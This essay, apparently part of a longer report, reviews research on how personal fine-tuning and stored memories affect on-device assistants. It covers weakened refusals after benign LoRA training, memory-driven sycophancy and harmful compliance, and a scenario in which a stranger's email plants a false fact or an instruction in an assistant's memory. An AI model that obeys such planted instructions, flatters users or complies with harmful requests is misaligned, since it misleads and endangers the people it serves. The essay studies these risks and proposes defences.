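Vendors train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that customers could accidentally undo some of this training by fine-tuning a model on common, harmless datasets, though deliberately harmful data did more damage.

Later work shows that the kind of data matters. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, mostly by training LoRA adapters. They counted a version as weakened if it complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model, and 84 versions were weakened. The table covers the adapters for seven of the models, with three training runs per model on each dataset.

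| Training data | Weakened versions | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3 of 21 | A few points at most |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

All three weakened GSM8K versions came from one model, whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 percentage points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 0.7% of such requests before training, and with 34% to 59% after adapter training on any of the three instruction datasets. Retraining all its weights on the same data raised compliance further, to between 54% and 84%.

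None of these datasets came from one person's phone. An adapter that sorts films into 15 categories resembles the narrow tasks that did little harm, while one that learns to write Ben's emails is more like the general instructions. If that comparison holds, some of the most useful personal adapters would also be the riskiest.

Ben's history is probably long enough to cause the problem. In Cao and colleagues' weakened versions, compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after only 200 examples. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model went from complying with 4% of harmful requests to 94% after ten harmless examples. The gap between these results suggests that the choice of examples and training settings matters a great deal.

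Other tests found little or no damage. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Only the smallest gave more harmful answers on average by the end. The two largest finished about where they started, and the 4-billion-parameter model improved. Four of the five datasets covered narrow tasks with checkable answers, which may explain the difference from Cao and colleagues' results. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), harmless training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

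Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, and that the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Some apparent losses of safety may therefore be losses of ability. This is unlikely to explain Cao and colleagues' results, because their judges had a separate category for incoherent text.

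### What the weakened models still distinguish

A model might comply because training has erased the difference between harmful and harmless requests from its internal state, or because that difference no longer leads to a refusal. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's internal numbers into a harmfulness score. For each original model, they fitted probes that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and measured the separation as

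d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores within each group

They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the separation was 97% to 113% of its original size in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the weakened versions retained a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

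This suggests that a vendor could ship a probe with the base model and use it to check each request before the adapted model answers. A probe for one layer needs only a few thousand numbers, and when applied at the last word of a request, it classified at least 97.7% of test requests correctly in every version. But Cao and colleagues did not test their probes as a filter, and the probes did less well on requests from unfamiliar sources. False alarms would matter too, since a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests would interrupt a family making 40 requests a day about once every two or three days.

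### Protecting an adapter

*DataShield* (2026) divides existing defences into those that protect the weights and those that select the training data. A training program can freeze the weights most important to safety, limit how far they move, or repair them afterwards. It can also look for training examples that weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that an ordinary toxicity filter will miss these examples because they contain nothing toxic.

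SaLoRA, a defence of the first type, raised the refusal rate to 99% in the experiment where ordinary LoRA had raised it to 95%. It did much less against deliberate misuse. When explicitly harmful questions and answers made up 5% of the training data, attacks succeeded 84% to 88% of the time with SaLoRA and 94% to 96% without it. SaLoRA could therefore protect Ben from an accident, but it would not stop an owner who wanted to train the model not to refuse.

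*HyperSafe* (2026) describes a separate network that restores safety while the model is running. Ordinary adapters had raised the rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. The extra network cut that rate to below 1% and changed accuracy on the main task by no more than one percentage point. Its parameter count was 3–4% of the protected model's. For a 1.7-billion-parameter phone model, that share would be 51 to 68 million parameters, three or four times the size of the personal adapter in Heirloom.

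*On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025), which describes a phone system that combines several adapters, warns that both training adapters and merging them can weaken safeguards. A vendor's safety test of the base model is therefore weak evidence about the model Ben ends up with. His phone could test each new adapter overnight on a fixed set of harmful requests and keep the old one if the new one refused too few.

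### Agreeing with a familiar user

Memories can make a model more agreeable without any training, because they change its input. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 American college students. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

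Each model answered under three conditions: without context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile that software had extracted from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
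| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the memories. For Llama 4 Scout, even unrelated conversations with nothing about the student added 15 points. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, shows that a model can use personal context without becoming more agreeable. For the other four, a simple precaution would be to leave the profile out when users ask whether they were wrong.

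Jain and colleagues also found that explanations of political topics drifted towards each student's own views, but only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. In those cases, students rated the explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their politics on a four-point scale.

User ratings are unlikely to reveal the problem. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of an assistant without knowing which was which. These were the original model, one that had learned from everyone's ratings together, one that had also learned a short code for each person, and one that was given a written profile of the person.

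On a 100-point scale, people rated the version with personal codes 5.8 points above the original and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. The version with written profiles scored 3.6 points below the original, largely because its answers were shorter. The two versions trained on ratings were also half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, and people rated more sycophantic conversations higher even after the researchers adjusted for length.

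Most of the benefit therefore came from pooled ratings, and perhaps much of the flattery did too. The main analysis of sycophancy grouped the two trained versions together, so it cannot show whether the personal codes made the flattery worse. *PRISM-X* also did not test a separate adapter trained only on one person's approval, which Williams and colleagues had expected to be riskier.

### Five days of relationship advice

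A personalised assistant might also change its user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

- In the control group, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next.
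- In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- In the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire that the person had completed beforehand.

People in the memory and survey groups noticed that the chatbot knew more about them. The table separates the effects of repeated use from those of personalisation.

| Outcome | Change over five days | Difference due to personalisation |
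|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose in all groups | None found |
| Perceived competence and usefulness | Rose in all groups | None found |
| Depth of conversations, as people reported it | Rose in all groups | None found |
| Personal details in people's messages | Rose in all groups | Rose faster with memory |
| Willingness to follow the advice | Rose in all groups | Lower in both personalised groups on day one |
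| Comfort asking experts for advice | Fell in the control and memory groups | Higher in the survey group than in the control group |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Tested only at the end | None found |
| Regret about sharing information | Measured at the end | None found |

Most of the change came from using a chatbot every day, whether or not it remembered anything. Closeness, for example, rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation per session. The researchers had planned for 380 people in each group so that they could reliably detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, but they got about 330. They could therefore have missed smaller effects of personalisation.

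The first-day difference may be due to the memory group's chatbot having instructions about tailoring its answers, which the control group's chatbot lacked. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but the memory group's chatbot had no memories on the first day.

The finding about personal details is more relevant to a device at home. People in the memory group revealed more and more about themselves, but didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate than the other groups did. An assistant could build up a detailed record of someone who doesn't feel they are telling it much. The result was exploratory, though, and the difference between the memory and control groups' overall averages narrowly missed statistical significance.

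The study did not test the effects of sycophancy, which Akbulut and colleagues think could compound those of personalisation. It also put personal information only into the chatbot's input, so it did not cover adapters. It covered only five days of assigned topics, while a family may keep a speaker for years.

### True memories that excuse harmful requests

Accurate memories can weaken refusals as well as encourage flattery. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five language models harmless memories from the chat histories of ten invented users, then sent the models harmful requests. A model that remembers a user loves hiking, for instance, may treat a dangerous question about fire as a question about campfires.

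The researchers tried five memory systems, each of which added three memories to a request. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of requests without memories and between 24.5% and 29.3% with them. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9% to between 21.4% and 30.9%. Its rate on self-harm requests rose more, from 1% to between 20% and 40%.

The subject of the memories mattered more than their number. When the researchers added conversations about a particular worry, such as money, harmful answers increased mainly for requests on related subjects. Detailed memories also tended to increase harmful answers more than abstract ones did. In four of the five models, the safest memory system was one that stored memories as more general summaries. Guo and colleagues reduced the effect by having the model check, before answering, whether memories were making a harmful request seem legitimate.

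*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found a weak effect in the opposite direction. Assistants that use software tools were slightly less likely to carry out harmful tasks when given personal information such as a mental health condition. This protection was fragile when the prompt also contained a simple attempt to bypass the safeguards. Personal context can push a model either way, so a vendor needs to test its safeguards with memories switched on.

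### False and hostile memories

Suppose Ana lets her assistant read her email, and a stranger emails her a false claim that her pharmacy has moved. If the assistant saves this as a fact, it could give her the wrong address when she asks where to collect her tablets, perhaps weeks later. The stranger could also plant an instruction in the assistant's memory, such as to always recommend a particular shop. The model receives Ana's request and the saved memories as a single input, so it may follow the stranger's instruction as if it were hers.

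Such a record is hard to notice because it affects a response only when the search program retrieves it. It remains after the conversation ends and can remain even after the base model is replaced. If the assistant repeats the wrong address and later saves a summary of that conversation, Ana's memory will contain two false records, and deleting the first will leave the second.

A carefully designed system would store the source of every memory and ask Ana before saving anything from an email or web page. It would treat such text as information, never as her instructions. When she deleted a record, it would also find later records based on the deleted one. These measures reduce the risk, but a model can still misjudge which text to trust.

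*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends letting users inspect, edit and delete both their written profile and the adapters linked to it, and letting them use the assistant without personalisation. If the strange advice stops when Ana turns personalisation off, the cause is probably in her memories or her adapter.

She can read and delete the memories one by one, but if the phone trained the adapter on a false record, she also has to replace the adapter. If she cannot find the record, she can erase the whole memory, but that also deletes everything true in it. Dated backups would let her restore the memory as it was before the stranger's email arrived.

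### What the vendor cannot see

A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can search conversations for signs of misuse and notice when a new kind of complaint appears. If a device keeps everything local, its vendor knows which base model it shipped but not what the adapter has learned, what the memory contains or what anyone asked. If someone in the home uses the model to write threatening messages, the vendor has no record of the conversation to investigate.

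The same privacy isolates a person in crisis. If somebody tells a local assistant that they want to die, no one at the company can read the message, so any help has to start with the device. *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) explores one way to do this by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a device, to classify messages about mental health.

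The device's response should depend on how often such a classifier is wrong. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and the classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of all other conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 real crises and 999 false ones, so about one flag in 12 would be right. That accuracy is good enough for showing a helpline number or offering to call a friend, but not for alerting the police. The classifier should probably read the message without the user's memories, given how much memories weakened DeepSeek's answers about self-harm.

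### Observing trends without reading conversations

Vendors can measure how people use AI features without showing their staff individual records. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does this. Sending transcripts to an ordinary server would expose them, while analysing them on the phone would require a small model and could slow the phone down. Google's system uses the same kind of encrypted uploads and trusted execution environments as its newer keyboard training. A 4-billion-parameter language model classifies each upload separately, and the software clears the model's internal state before the next one. Another program counts the uploads in each category and releases only noisy totals.

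Google has used the system to find out which topics come up in transcripts from its Recorder app. Its analysts can write a new question for the language model without changing the privacy guarantee. Even if someone wrote a question to single out Ana's upload, the noise in the total would hide her answer.

The program also has to limit how many categories one upload can affect, because a higher limit requires more noise. It sets the limit automatically, using roughly the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload in a sample. It adds noise to this step too, because the choice of limit could otherwise leak information. For example, an attacker could surround Ana's upload with 82 fake ones that have one category and 17 that have two. Without noise, the 83rd of the 100 values would be Ana's own, and would reveal whether she had a second, embarrassing category.

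The guarantee covers each upload separately, so it is weaker for someone whose phone uploads often. Like the keyboard system, this one can leak information through side channels, and outsiders cannot verify that it enforces its deletion deadlines. Daly and colleagues note that phone owners can opt out of the keyboard training.

A vendor could use this kind of analysis to count the new adapters that fail a refusal test, or to check whether sycophantic answers become more common after an update. But it can detect only problems that many devices share. It would miss the false pharmacy address in Ana's memory, and counting people in crisis would not help any of them.

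### Getting a correction to the device

When a vendor fixes a fault in the base model, the fix still has to reach each home. A phone may be short of storage or set to postpone updates, and its personal adapter may not work with the corrected model.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, carrying film-tagging preferences over to a new base model could take under an hour. But if the phone had kept none of its owner's history and had to work out how long to train, the estimate was 14.8 hours, longer than a night's charge. To avoid delaying a safety correction, it would make more sense to install the new base model immediately with the vendor's general adapter and restore Ben's personal one later, though he would lose some accuracy in the meantime.

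Restoring his preferences might also restore old faults, because Heirloom copies the old model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Chen and colleagues' main experiments covered film tags, ratings and headlines. They did not measure refusals or sycophancy, so it is untested whether the method can carry unsafe behaviour onto a corrected base model.

The risk probably depends on what kind of output the new model learns from. For film tags, the old model supplies only probabilities for 15 labels, so the new model isn't trained on its responses to dangerous requests. For free text, the old model writes whole answers for the new one to imitate. If Heirloom transferred an email or advice assistant this way, those answers could include flattery. Researchers could test this by taking a personal model known to be sycophantic or to refuse too little, transferring it to a corrected base and repeating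 the safety tests. They would also need to transfer a model without these faults for comparison, because the new training could weaken refusals by itself.

### What stays in one home

The main argument for personal instances is that they limit damage to one instance. A stranger who plants a false memory in Ana's assistant does not change Ben's, and attackers have no central store of personal histories and adapters to break into.

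Containment works less well for faults in the training method. All 21 of Cao and colleagues' Alpaca adapters weakened refusals, even though they came from seven different models. Many adapters in a fleet could therefore fail in the same way despite their owners' different histories, and these failures would be harder to count than failures in a shared model.

Unlike users of a shared model, Ana can delete her adapter and memories and return to the base model the same day, without asking the vendor or affecting anyone else. But she has to suspect a fault first. She may not notice that the assistant has stopped refusing dangerous requests until a child or a guest makes one. She may also not see flattery as a fault, since people in *PRISM-X* tended to prefer the more flattering conversations. To help her notice faults, the assistant could occasionally show her two answers to the same question,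 one with personalisation and one without, and point out where they disagree.
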